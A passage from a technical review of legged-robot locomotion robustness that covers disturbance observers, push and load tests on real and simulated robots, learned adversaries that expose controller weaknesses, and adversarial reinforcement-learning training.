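The disturbance on the right is unknown, and replacing it by means of the first equation brings the acceleration back. The observer avoids this by storing a different quantity, the estimate minus L × inertia × joint speed. The acceleration cancels out of its update rule:

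rate of change of stored quantity = −L × (motor torque + known torques + estimate)

Adding L × inertia × joint speed back to the stored quantity gives the estimate, so the observer never needs the acceleration.

The constant L determines how quickly the estimate catches up with the disturbance. If the disturbance is constant, the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−Lt), where t is the time in seconds. If the disturbance changes by at most d per second, the error eventually falls to d/L or less. With L = 1, the value Han and colleagues use, if a load suddenly adds 10 newton-metres at a joint, the estimate reaches 6.3 newton-metres after one second and 9.5 after three. If the disturbance grows by 2 newton-metres per second, the estimate settles 2 newton-metres behind it. A larger L would reduce this lag but let through more sensor noise. The bound applies only to the estimate and does not guarantee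 that the robot keeps its balance.

The observer is too slow to track abrupt changes in foot contact, so Han and colleagues use joint torques and motion sensors to calculate the contact forces separately, then include them in the known torques.

In PACE, the controller subtracts the estimate from the motor torque, which directly cancels part of the disturbance, and the policy also receives the estimate as an extra input. Both are in place during training. The baseline already infers hidden conditions by teacher-student training, so the comparison measures what the observer adds.

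In *ADAPT*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a similar observer for the Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid. It gives the policy estimates of the disturbances for the whole body and all 29 joints, but does not correct the torques itself. Its L is 3, so its estimate catches up faster, but a filter then removes most variation faster than once per second. They acknowledge that the estimate lags behind sudden pushes.

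### How far the tests go

The table compares results from these four studies and three others. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (Spoljaric, Yan and Lee, 2025) lets a quadruped's policy adjust joint stiffness as well as joint targets. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) controls a Unitree Go2 with a mixture of experts, in which several small networks process the recent history and another network sets the weight given to each. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) trains a policy that adjusts the footholds, timing and forces of a conventional controller for a simulated Go2.

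The rows start with disturbances inside the training range, followed by larger ones, and end with kinds that the training did not include or the study does not list.

| Source | Disturbance | Trained range | Tested value | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banuş and colleagues | Instant push | up to 3 m/s | up to 2 m/s | simulation | no falls |
| Spoljaric and colleagues | Push | 50–150 N | up to 150 N | simulation | 98.7–100% survived, depending on controller |
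| Spoljaric and colleagues | Push | 50–150 N | up to 300 N | simulation | 81.6–90.4% survived |
| Banuş and colleagues | Instant sideways push | up to 3 m/s | 3.8 m/s right, 4.2 m/s left | simulation | half survived |
| Lyu and colleagues | Steady pull on a humanoid's torso | up to 40 N | 60 N | simulation | less drift than without the observer |
| Han and colleagues | Load on the body | up to 3 kg | 11.5 kg | hardware | carried; baseline carried 7.5 kg |
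| Spoljaric and colleagues | Load on the body | up to 3 kg | 5 kg | hardware | kept walking |
| Wu and colleagues | Obstacle to climb | up to 27.5 cm | 30 cm | hardware | 17 of 20; other controllers 0 of 20 |
| Lee and colleagues | Load on the body | none | 10 kg | hardware | crossed steps up to 13.4 cm |
| Han and colleagues | Step down | flat ground only | 16 cm | hardware | 5 of 5; baseline 0 of 5 |
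| Kumar and colleagues | Stairs down on a trail | no stairs | real stairs | hardware | 70% of trials |
| Han and colleagues | Sideways push | none listed | 80 N for 0.48 s | simulation | recovered in 72 ms |
| Wu and colleagues | Sudden sideways pull | none listed | 80–100 N | hardware | 18 of 20; other controllers 5–11 of 20 |

### Heavier loads and steady forces

On real robots, tolerance of extra weight extends past the training range more consistently than other kinds of robustness. The Lite3 was trained with at most 3 kg of extra weight, but even the baseline carried 7.5 kg before failing at 8 kg. Correcting the motor torques alone raised the limit to 11 kg. PACE, which also gives the policy the estimate, raised it to 11.5 kg, almost the robot's own weight. Han and colleagues report a single limit for each method, so the last half kilogram may be due to chance.

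Lee and colleagues and Spoljaric and colleagues also tested loads larger than those used in training, and Xie and colleagues' Laikago carried 8 to 10 kg without training on varied mass. Robots can probably handle untrained loads because a load acts steadily and the necessary correction grows roughly in proportion to it. The joint springs already respond in proportion, and the observer's equation holds for a load of any size, until the motors reach their limits.

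PACE also followed commands more closely under such changes. Han and colleagues simulated eleven conditions involving added loads, shifts in the centre of mass and motors weakened to 80% of their strength. On average, PACE's velocity error was 57% lower than the baseline's and 18% lower than that of HIMLOCO, an earlier method that infers the robot's surroundings from how its body responds. At a commanded speed of 2 m/s, twice the trained maximum, the baseline fell repeatedly at first, while PACE kept walking with a median forward velocity error of 0.11 m/s.

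For the humanoid, Lyu and colleagues compared their policy with one trained the same way but without the disturbance estimate. In simulation, they pulled steadily on the torso for ten seconds with up to 1.5 times the force used in training. The policy with the estimate kept closer to its commanded speed and heading, and its advantage was larger under stronger forces. On the real robot, they hung weights of 1, 2 and 4 kg from one hand and ran three trials per condition. Under the policy without the estimate, the load pulled the robot's body over, and the robot drifted further sideways as the weight increased. With the estimate, the robot leaned away from the load and walked straighter.

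PACE and ADAPT thus agree on two very different machines, although they are not fully independent: Jindou Jia is an author of both.

### Pushes inside and beyond the training range

Simulated robots rarely fall when pushed within the range they trained on, but even a well-practised push can cause a fall. Banuş and colleagues trained with instant velocity changes of up to 3 m/s and drew the harder ones more often. All three of their trained policies survived every test push of up to 2 m/s, whether forwards, backwards, left, right, up or down, but falls began above that speed, before the pushes reached the trained maximum.

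Performance inside the training range may also be a poor guide to performance beyond it. Spoljaric and colleagues tested six controllers with pushes lasting 0.1 seconds. Two had fixed joint stiffness, and the other four could vary it in different ways. The table below gives the share of pushes each controller survived, and the right-hand column also includes the weaker pushes.

| Stiffness | Up to 150 N (trained range) | Up to 300 N |
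|---|---|---|
| One value per joint type (hips, thighs, knees) | 100% | 81.6% |
| Fixed, high | 99.8% | 81.8% |
| One value per leg | 99.7% | 85.7% |
| Leg and joint-type values combined | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Fixed, low | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| A separate value for every joint | 98.7% | 90.4% |

The best and worst controllers in the trained range switched ranks over the full range. If the forces were spread evenly, the controller that was best in the trained range survived about 69% of the pushes between 150 and 300 N, and the one that was worst survived about 85%. An engineer who chose a controller by its score in the trained range would have picked the one that handles harder pushes worst.

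This reversal comes from one study in one simulator. The scores inside the range differ by barely more than a percentage point, so a second training run could easily change their order. The gap at high force is much larger, but the controller that survived best there also followed its commanded velocity worst. Spoljaric and colleagues chose one value per leg for their hardware tests because it tracked velocity best and came second in survival. On the real robot, they tested loads and outdoor ground but reported no push limits.

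PACE's fast recovery was also measured in simulation. While the Lite3 walked at 1 m/s, Han and colleagues pushed it sideways with 80 N, about 70% of its weight, for 0.48 seconds. They measured how long the robot took after the push to get within 0.12 m/s of its commanded velocity and stay there, with its turning rate also close to the command. PACE took 72 milliseconds, the version that only corrected torques took 144, the baseline took 204 and HIMLOCO took 300.

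The observer can explain only part of this. If the push adds a constant torque at a joint, an observer with L = 1 has detected about 38% of it by the time the push ends. For the next 72 milliseconds, it keeps compensating for a force that is no longer there. Han and colleagues attribute the recovery to the policy and the torque correction together, not to the observer's speed alone. They report only one push, with a fixed direction and starting time, and a push at another point in the stride might produce different times.

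HIMLOCO's result supports the earlier distinction between steady forces and sharp kicks. Its velocity error was lower than the baseline's under all eleven steady changes, but it took about 50% longer than the baseline to recover from the push. Good performance under loads is therefore weak evidence that a robot will recover well from pushes.

Robustness also depends on the direction of the push. In tests by Spoljaric and colleagues and by Banuş and colleagues, simulated quadrupeds withstood pushes from the front, behind, or both better than pushes from the side. Banuş and colleagues' robot survived 70% of backward pushes at 5 m/s, but half of the sideways pushes at around 4 m/s knocked it down. When they trained a policy that could not adjust its footholds, the sideways limits dropped by about 1 m/s, as the capture point formula would suggest.

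The controller from Banuş and colleagues also survived 77% of all the test pushes, compared with 54% for a standard policy built on the recipe of Rudin and colleagues. But the two were trained differently, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the design and how much from practising with harder pushes. Banuş and colleagues note that a standard policy could also be optimized for these pushes.

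### Conditions of a kind never trained

Lee and colleagues trained their policy only on rigid hills, steps and stairs. The real ANYmal then walked through mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation, and it never fell in the forest where the team compared it with a conventional controller. Two robots using the policy also completed four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. Kumar and colleagues' A1 robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement or pebbles, and less often on stairs.

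Lee and colleagues conclude that simulating the full variety of the physical world may not be necessary. Kumar and colleagues argue that training should cover what the robot will encounter, so they trained on varied terrain, loads and friction. These views are compatible if a new material affects the joints in a familiar way. Snow never appeared in the simulator, but a foot that sinks or catches in it makes the leg move differently from its command, as an unexpected step does. When a front foot of Lee and colleagues' ANYmal struck a step, the policy lifted that foot to 22.5 cm on the next stride, compared with 12.9 cm in normal walking. The response was the same whether the obstacle touched the foot or the shin. Whether a condition counts as new therefore depends on whether one describes the ground or its effect on the robot.

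Randomizing the robot's own physics does not guarantee this kind of transfer. Han and colleagues trained all their policies on flat ground, with varied loads, motors and friction, and tested each five times on several real surfaces:

| Real surface | Baseline | Torque correction only | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagstones | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Lawn | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sand | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
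| Gravel road | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Large rocks | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

On these surfaces, torque correction accounts for the whole improvement. PACE failed one more time than torque correction alone on large rocks, which is too little to show that the policy's additional input does harm. That input seemed to help on step-downs. The baseline succeeded in four of five attempts at 8 cm and in none from 10 cm upwards. Torque correction alone succeeded every time up to 12 cm, four times out of five at 14 cm and never at 16 cm, where PACE succeeded all five times. No method succeeded above 16 cm.

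However, five successes do not prove that a robot is reliable. One that succeeds only 55% of the time would still pass all five trials about 5% of the time. The evidence that the robot differs from the baseline is much stronger than the evidence for its exact limit.

Spoljaric and colleagues' robot also walked on grass, mud and sand after training only on a flat floor, and it had neither an observer nor a long memory. Several robots have thus succeeded on new terrain, but no single mechanism explains all of these results.

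Policies trained on the same ranges can also perform very differently. Wu and colleagues trained their mixture of experts and three earlier methods under consistent settings, with friction coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5, then tested all four on real tiled stairs with a coefficient of 0.38, below that range. The mixture of experts climbed all 85 steps, while the others managed 12, 18 and 24. Successive steps are not independent trials, but the gap is large. Evidently, how a policy processes its recent history matters as well as the range it trained on.

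### Why push tests on real robots are rare

The most informative hardware push results here come from Wu and colleagues, who pulled the Go2 sharply sideways with 80 to 100 N. Their policy stayed up in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 11 for the next best, an earlier teacher-student method they had built on. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The robot also withstood repeated pulls of 25 to 40 N and landed safely after a 60 cm drop. Wu and colleagues do not list pushes among the quantities they randomized, but their policy trained on stairs and obstacles, where missteps also disturb its balance.

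A 100 N pull changes the velocity of a 15 kg robot by about 0.7 m/s if it lasts a tenth of a second and by 3.3 m/s if it lasts half a second. Comparing such a test with the simulated pushes in the table would therefore require knowing how long the pull lasted, as well as where on the robot it was applied and when in the stride it occurred.

Test disturbances are hard to reproduce by hand. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) note that researchers have for decades tested legged robots by pushing and kicking them, dragging them with ropes, poking them with sticks and swinging balls at them. Hardly any of these tests can be standardized. A hand, for example, gives way when the robot resists, so the same person may apply different forces to two robots.

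Such tests can still show that a skill transfers. In *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues trained a two-legged medical exoskeleton in simulation with pushes that peaked at 800 N and lasted 0.4 seconds. They simulated one average patient, but the real machine recovered from shoves and kicks while carrying different people. This is good evidence that the policy works on hardware, but it does not show how much of the 800 N used in training the real machine can withstand.

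Weng and colleagues instead used a linear impactor, a machine already common in other kinds of standardized testing. Theirs uses compressed air to deliver a repeatable blow along a straight line. They compared three controllers, one of them commercial, on Digit, a two-legged robot that walked on the spot while the impactor struck it from the front. The study shows that laboratories can measure such blows on a real legged robot, but it covers only one robot, one task and one direction of impact.

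The standards organization ASTM began work on a common push test in June 2023, with Weng as technical contact, and announced it publicly about a month later. ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) justifies the project on the grounds that no standard exists in the area. When ASTM (2023) announced the proposal, Weng said the aim was to measure accurately whether a robot can walk without falling over. The listing for ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* contains only this proposal and no active standard.

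Cost and the risk of damage also discourage push tests, since finding a robot's limit means making it fall. Wu and colleagues therefore test policies in a second simulator before choosing one for the real robot. They checked this method with a policy that had done well in training but badly on hardware. The second simulator predicted the real robot's velocity errors, joint safety and smoothness of motion more accurately than the training simulator did. But they ran this check on flat ground and 10 cm stairs, without pushes. A simulator can be accurate about one kind of disturbance and wrong about another, as the Laikago's limits showed. None of these studies measured the same limit for sharp pushes on a quadruped both in simulation and on the real robot.

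## Can a learned adversary make a robust robot fall?

In most push tests, an engineer picks the disturbances in advance or a computer draws them at random. A robot can pass a thousand such tests and still have a weakness that none of them exposed. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for such weaknesses with an adversary, a second policy that learns which disturbances make the walking policy fail. One adversary toppled a simulated ANYmal that had survived every random push up to the same maximum force. Another made a real ANYmal fail while it was running a policy from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition.

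### Average cases and worst cases

Random tests measure a robot's average performance. If it survives N tests without falling, its chance of falling in the next one is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, or 0.3% after 1,000 tests. This bound holds only for disturbances drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

The worst case is a different quantity. For pushes, one can express it as a force:

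F* = the smallest limit F at which some sequence of pushes, none stronger than F, makes the robot fall

A single fall under pushes of up to 100 N proves that F* is at most 100 N, but a robot that survives random pushes within that limit could still have an F* that low, because the test may not have included a sequence that makes it fall.

Such sequences can be very rare. Suppose a fall takes seven pushes within 1.4 seconds, each from the correct quadrant. A random sequence has a 1 in 4⁷ (16,384) chance of getting all seven right, so 1,000 attempts have only about a 6% chance of including a success. If a learning adversary earns some reward whenever the robot tilts, it can improve the sequence one push at a time instead of having to guess all seven at once.

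### What the adversary learns to do

Shi and colleagues kept the walking policy fixed and trained the adversary with PPO, the algorithm that usually trains the walking policy itself. The adversary receives the same readings as the walking policy and chooses new disturbances just as often. It does not need to know how anyone trained its target. In each step, its reward is:

reward = −1 + 0.1 × g + 0.05 × (roll rate² + pitch rate²) + 5 × torque excess

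The adversary receives the −1 at every step until the robot fails, so it does best by ending the episode quickly. At 50 steps a second, the penalties total −70 if the robot falls after 1.4 seconds and −1,000 if it walks for 20 seconds, ignoring the discount on later rewards.

The other terms give the adversary feedback on its progress. The quantity g measures the body's orientation, from −1 when the robot is level to 1 when it is on its back. The torque excess adds up how far each joint exceeds its torque limit, as a fraction of that limit. The adversary receives −1.1 per step when the robot is level and steady. If the body tilts by 30 degrees and rolls at 2 radians per second, the reward rises to about −0.89, and one joint working 10% above its limit raises it by another 0.5.

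Without further restrictions, an adversary can make a robot fall in ways that reveal nothing about ordinary operation. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 10,000 N force on a 50 kg robot. They therefore limited the size of each disturbance, based on their experience with robots in the field. When they attacked the competition policy, they also let a disturbance change by at most a tenth of its maximum in each 0.02-second step, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to full strength.

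An adversary trained with plain reinforcement learning also tended to jump between one extreme and the other, which real sensor errors rarely do. To make it smoother, Shi and colleagues added a penalty to its training:

penalty = λ × ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₃‖ × …

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and each ‖W‖ is the norm of one layer of the adversary's network, which is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron of that layer. The functions between the layers cannot enlarge a change, so if no input changes by more than 0.1, the outputs of a layer with a norm of 2 change by at most 0.2, and those of a following layer with a norm of 3 change by at most 0.6. The product of the norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Keeping the product small makes the disturbances change gradually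 as the robot's state changes.

### Pushes of the same strength

Shi and colleagues began with a simple target, a simulated ANYmal that walked without any view of the ground. They trained it with Rudin and colleagues' code but left out random pushes. The robot had to walk forwards over flat ground at 0.4 m/s while horizontal forces of up to 100 N along each axis acted on its body. A force of 100 N is about a fifth of the weight of a 50 kg robot.

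They compared the adversary with four standard tests:

- a constant force, chosen at random
- a new random force every two seconds
- a force of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
- a single random push lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the adversary made the robot fall every time.

The adversary's pushes and the random ones were matched in strength but not in timing. The adversary could change its force at every step, while the random tests changed theirs at most once every two seconds. Some of the adversary's advantage may therefore come from pushing in quick succession, which the random tests never did.

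Comparing people with a slower learned adversary helps separate the effect of speed from that of skill. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the same simulated robot using joysticks. After learning the controls, each had five minutes. They could push the robot with up to 100 N along each axis and override its sideways and turning commands by up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s. Only three volunteers made it fall.

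For this contest, the adversary could act only five times a second and had no joint readings, since people could not see those values either. It still toppled the robot after an average of 1.38 seconds. The three successful volunteers needed 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average, and the falls they caused were less violent. The adversary had practised for a whole training run, so the contest is weak evidence of what a person could find in a month. But five minutes of expert testing is a poor way to find weaknesses, because 97 people missed a serious one.

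This robot had never been trained with pushes, which might explain why it fell. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a similar policy, this time with a view of the terrain, under random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. A new adversary with the same force limit still made it fall. But when the team lowered the adversary's limit until the robot could withstand it, the policy trained with random pushes tolerated stronger forces than one trained without them.

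*Keep on Going*, a 2026 study by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, found an even sharper contrast in the two-legged Unitree G1. They trained simulated humanoids to walk over rough terrain and to imitate human movements, and disturbed the robots' sensor readings and motor commands. The random and adversarial disturbances had the same limits. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Training of the humanoid's policy | Random disturbances | Learned adversary |
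|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |

The second policy is clearly better in the random test, but both policies fail every time against the adversary, even though the second was trained on disturbances of the same kind and size.

Training also penalized that adversary slightly for each step in which it interfered, so it learned to wait. An earlier version of the study, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), describes one such attack. The adversary did nothing while the robot crossed flat ground, then made it fall with a few disturbances as it prepared to climb the stairs. Random disturbances of the same size can also occur at that moment, but they seldom combine in a way that makes the robot fall.

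Which sensor readings an adversary disturbs can matter as much as when it disturbs them. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) disturbed the sensor readings of a simulated four-wheeled robot as it navigated to a goal. The robot still reached the goal when they spread a fixed amount of disturbance evenly over all the readings, but when they concentrated the same amount on the readings from the front, it ran into hazards and never arrived.

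### Attacking the competition policy

The harder target was the policy from the Subterranean Challenge. It has a memory, perceives the ground ahead, and had rarely failed in the field. Its lead developer, Takahiro Miki, also co-wrote the attack study. Shi and colleagues gave the adversary three channels, which represent problems a robot could plausibly meet.

| Channel | Limit | What it represents |
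|---|---|---|
| Velocity command | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways; 0.5 rad/s turning | bad instructions from a user or navigation software |
| Orientation reading | 3 degrees of roll, pitch and yaw | errors in the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading |
| Force on the feet | 15 N along each axis | stumbling and slipping |

All three limits are modest. For a body 0.5 m above the ground, a tilt error of 3 degrees misplaces the centre of mass by about 2.6 cm relative to the feet. The team compared the real robot's orientation estimate with motion capture and found errors of almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground. Such errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven surfaces. A force of 15 N is about 3% of the weight of a 50 kg robot.

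In simulation, an adversary could make the robot fall using any two channels or all three, but not using one alone. The usual tests vary one thing at a time, so they can miss such failures. *SafeMind* (2026), for instance, presents a quadruped controller that had no failures in 200 trials of each of four stress tests: a 50 N push, a sudden loss of friction, 0.3 seconds without perception, and a 10 cm drop. These results are good evidence about each disturbance separately, but they don't show what happens if the robot loses perception just as it reaches a slippery patch.

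Combinations may work because one error makes the robot more vulnerable to another, though this is hard to prove. For example, a sudden sideways command makes the robot shift its weight and depend on its next foothold, and a false tilt reading at that moment can put the foot in the wrong place. The robot would have enough margin to recover from either error alone. Shi and colleagues give a more general reason to test several channels at once, which is that well-developed controllers usually fail in practice from a combination of factors.

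The team attacked the real ANYmal only through its commands and orientation readings, because nobody can accurately reproduce an adversary's foot forces on hardware. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance in both simulation and reality, with similar joint movements. An automatic stop protected the hardware by cutting in just before the real robot hit the floor. When the team limited the errors to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both settings.

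The match between simulation and hardware is the strongest part of the study, since it rules out the possibility that the adversary merely exploited a flaw in the simulator. The threshold between 2 and 3 degrees is less certain. The smaller errors were tested by scaling down an attack learned with larger ones, and an adversary trained from the start with a limit of 2 degrees might have found a different sequence that worked. The experiment also doesn't estimate how often such a fall would happen by chance. Real orientation errors reach similar sizes, but they aren't coordinated with bad commands. A policy can therefore have a low F*, or its equivalent for tilt errors, and still fall very rarely in ordinary use.

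In simulation, the adversary could also use the terrain. Near stairs, it first turned the robot to an unfavourable angle at the edge and then made it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first.

Conventional controllers can have such weaknesses too. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary against a simulated Unitree A1 run by a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans the next moments of movement from equations of motion. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, the adversary made the A1 fall as well.

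### Why lowering the robot's reward was not enough

A common way to train an adversary is to give it the negative of the robot's reward, which makes the contest a zero-sum game. Shi and colleagues tried this, but the adversary did not make the robot fall.

This happens because a fall ends the episode, which stops both the robot's reward and the adversary's. If the adversary can instead keep the robot on its feet but walking so badly that the robot's reward is negative, the adversary gains reward with every further step. For example, if it can hold the robot's reward at −0.2 per step, it gains 200 over 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, but only 14 if it topples the robot after 70 steps. In the experiment, the adversary accordingly caused poor velocity tracking and high joint torques.

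The team then removed other parts of their own reward to see which ones mattered:

| Adversary's reward | Training rounds until it settled | Robot fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 240 | yes |
| Negative of the robot's reward | 320 | no |
| No penalty while the robot is up | 280 | no |
| No reward for tilting and shaking | 650 | yes |
| No reward for excess torque | 720 | yes |

The penalty for every step the robot survives was indispensable. The terms for tilting, shaking and torque mainly saved time.

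*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which attacks a simulated quadruped, still uses the zero-sum version to avoid designing a separate reward by hand. This makes sense if the aim is to find conditions in which the robot performs badly. But an engineer who wants to know whether the robot can fall has to reward the adversary for causing falls, because a search for low reward may find only clumsy walking.

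### Repairing the policy and attacking it again

Shi and colleagues also used the attacks to improve the competition policy. They resumed its training in simulation with the original reward and let the adversary use all three channels. Each robot had a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. The researchers kept this chance low because robots that fall too often during training learn to move too cautiously.

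Then they trained a new adversary against the repaired policy and raised the limit on orientation errors to 5 degrees. The new adversary could not make the robot fall in simulation or on the real ANYmal, even when an operator also pushed the real robot. The repaired robot also coped better with a wet, slippery whiteboard and a soft mattress, on which the original quickly lost its balance.

The repair did little harm to ordinary walking. On flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, the average velocity error changed by at most 0.008 m/s. The average joint torque rose by up to 0.42 newton-metres on flat ground and stairs, and fell by 1.76 on rough ground. So the original policy had this weakness because its training had never included the sequences that would have exposed it, not because good tracking required it.

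Two experiments with the simpler policy show how narrow a repair can be. In one, the adversary could push the robot to one side only. The team trained the policy against those pushes, then let a new adversary push both ways. The new adversary toppled the robot mostly with pushes in the other direction.

For the second experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a policy only on pushes from roughly the front and back. The adversary learned to bring the robot down with leftward pushes. Further training made the robot more resistant to these, but the next adversary could still bring it down with rightward pushes. The robot could withstand stronger pushes in both directions only after a second round of further training.

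This policy evidently had not learned a general rule for catching a sideways stumble. A quadruped's left and right sides are nearly mirror images, so it could have applied such a rule in both directions. The competition policy's success on the mattress suggests that its robustness did generalize, since the attacks did not include a mattress. The two policies differ in design and in how varied their training was, and the study does not show which difference matters. Experiments that compare adversarial training with other training would be needed to tell whether it usually gives broader robustness.

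### Looking for more than one weakness

Each adversary tended to learn a single kind of attack, even if the robot had several weaknesses. Shi and colleagues found other weaknesses by changing the adversary's reward. When they gave torque more weight, the adversary overloaded a knee motor. When they kept only the penalty for the robot's survival, the adversary made the robot's body hit one of its own front legs.

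Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, designed their search to find a variety of difficult terrains instead of difficult pushes. Their program describes each terrain by 64 numbers, which set the position, width, steepness, angle and height of eight overlapping bumps. It tests the robot 20 times on each terrain and records the kinds of problems that result, such as stumbles, collisions, hard footfalls or errors in following the commanded velocity. It sorts the terrains into a grid with one cell for each combination of problems, and keeps only the worst terrain in each cell. For a simulated ANYmal, the search filled 1,129 cells.

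A person would hardly think to test for some of the weaknesses. Cassie, a two-legged robot that went through the same procedure, veered to one side whenever it crossed a narrow platform of one particular width.

To find out whether the searched terrains were useful for training, the team trained ANYmal's policy further in three ways and counted how often it avoided hitting the ground or an obstacle with its body:

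| Further training | Hand-made terrains | Hard random terrains | Searched terrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made terrains only | 97.1% | 86.5% | 59.8% |
| Half hand-made, half hard random | 97.6% | 95.4% | 87.6% |
| Half hand-made, half searched | 98.0% | 97.6% | 91.4% |

The top row shows the same gap between average and worst cases, this time for terrain. A policy that looks nearly perfect on standard slopes and stairs fails two times in five on terrain chosen to make it fail. The middle row shows that most of the improvement came from hard random terrains, which need no search.

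These percentages have other limits. The program does not check whether a robot could cross a terrain, so some failures may be unavoidable, and some of the terrains are unrealistic. The percentages also leave out some failures, because a robot that gets stuck against an obstacle without hitting it with its body counts as a success.

A search on a real robot can make far fewer attempts. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) limited themselves to 30 tests of a real Unitree Go2 and varied only the velocity command. The first 10 commands were random. A program then chose the other 20 in batches of five, using the real results so far and up to 2,000 simulated runs.

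Because a failure in simulation may not occur in reality, the program trains a model to predict the real robot's error, then adjusts the prediction with simulated results for similar commands. The simulator gets a large weight when simulated and predicted real errors rise and fall together, and a weight near zero when they are unrelated. The program also favours commands unlike those already tested.

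About a fifth of the tests found with this method were severe failures, with an average tracking error of at least 1.0. A competing method found nearly as many failures overall, but no severe ones. The comparison used two repetitions of each method and no pushes, and these failures include large deviations from the commanded path as well as runs that ended early. Even so, the comparison suggests that a targeted search on hardware need not take hundreds of falls.

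### When the search finds nothing

A single successful attack proves that a robot has a weakness, but many failed attacks can miss it. Shi and colleagues' simple robot withstood a thousand random trials, attacks by 97 of 100 people, and a learned adversary with the wrong reward. If the team had stopped after any of these tests, they would have had some reason to conclude, wrongly, that the robot was robust.

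The same caution applies to the repaired competition policy. Its survival shows only that one kind of adversary, with particular limits and a particular reward, did not defeat it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to cover every weakness. Their adversary also did not alter the policy's 208 readings of ground height. They expect these to be vulnerable too, but their method may not be well suited to so many values. Because they could apply the adversary's forces only in simulation, the real robot never faced the full combination of commands, false readings and forces.

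*ContractionPPO* (2026) aims for a mathematical guarantee instead. It trains a quadruped's policy together with a second network, which defines a measure of distance between the robot's possible states. The goal is to certify that the distance between any two nearby motions of the controlled robot shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), where t is time and α is a positive rate. A robot nudged slightly off course in any direction would then return to its original motion, so no adversary would need to try every direction. Such a proof applies only to the equations of motion it starts from, so the robot may still fall if the real floor is more slippery than those equations assume.

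## Does training against an adversary give broader robustness?

Training a robot against an adversary that finds its weaknesses can also remove them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues used an adversary to repair a finished policy. The policy then also coped better with a soft mattress, although none of the attacks had involved one. Other teams alternate between training the robot and training the adversary over many rounds, so that new attacks appear as the robot learns to handle the old ones.

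Robustness from adversarial training is broad if the robot also resists disturbances that its adversary could not produce. For example, if the adversary can only push the robot, a heavier body or a false sensor reading would test this. Most experiments test only resistance to the kind of disturbance used in training, sometimes at greater strength.

### A game between two policies

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set up the training as a game. At every time step, both policies read the state of a simulated body. The robot's policy μ moves the joints, and the adversary's policy ν applies forces at fixed points, such as the feet. The robot then receives a reward r, and the adversary receives −r. If R(μ, ν) is the total reward the robot can expect, training aims for

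R* = max over μ of [min over ν of R(μ, ν)]

The minimum is the reward a robot policy still collects once the adversary has found the most damaging response to it, and the maximum selects the policy for which this reward is highest. Domain randomization maximizes an average instead. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that random environments guard only against common situations. The game has hardly changed since 2017, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) starts from the same formula.

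Solving the game exactly would take far too much computation, so Pinto and colleagues alternate:

1. Freeze the adversary and train the robot for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Freeze the robot and train the adversary for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Repeat both steps until the policies settle.

The robot and the adversary may never settle, as an invented game shows. Suppose a robot that braces to the left scores 100 against pushes from the left and 0 against pushes from the right, and the reverse if it braces to the right. A wide stance scores 70 against both. The wide stance is the solution to the game, because the adversary can reduce either of the others to 0. But while the adversary pushes only from the right, bracing to the right scores 100, so the robot learns to do that. The adversary then switches sides and the robot follows, so training never favours the wide stance. The simple quadruped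 policy that Shi, Zhang and colleagues attacked behaved much like this at first, when training against pushes in one direction left it vulnerable to pushes in the other. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that the solution can be prohibitively hard to find with deep networks.

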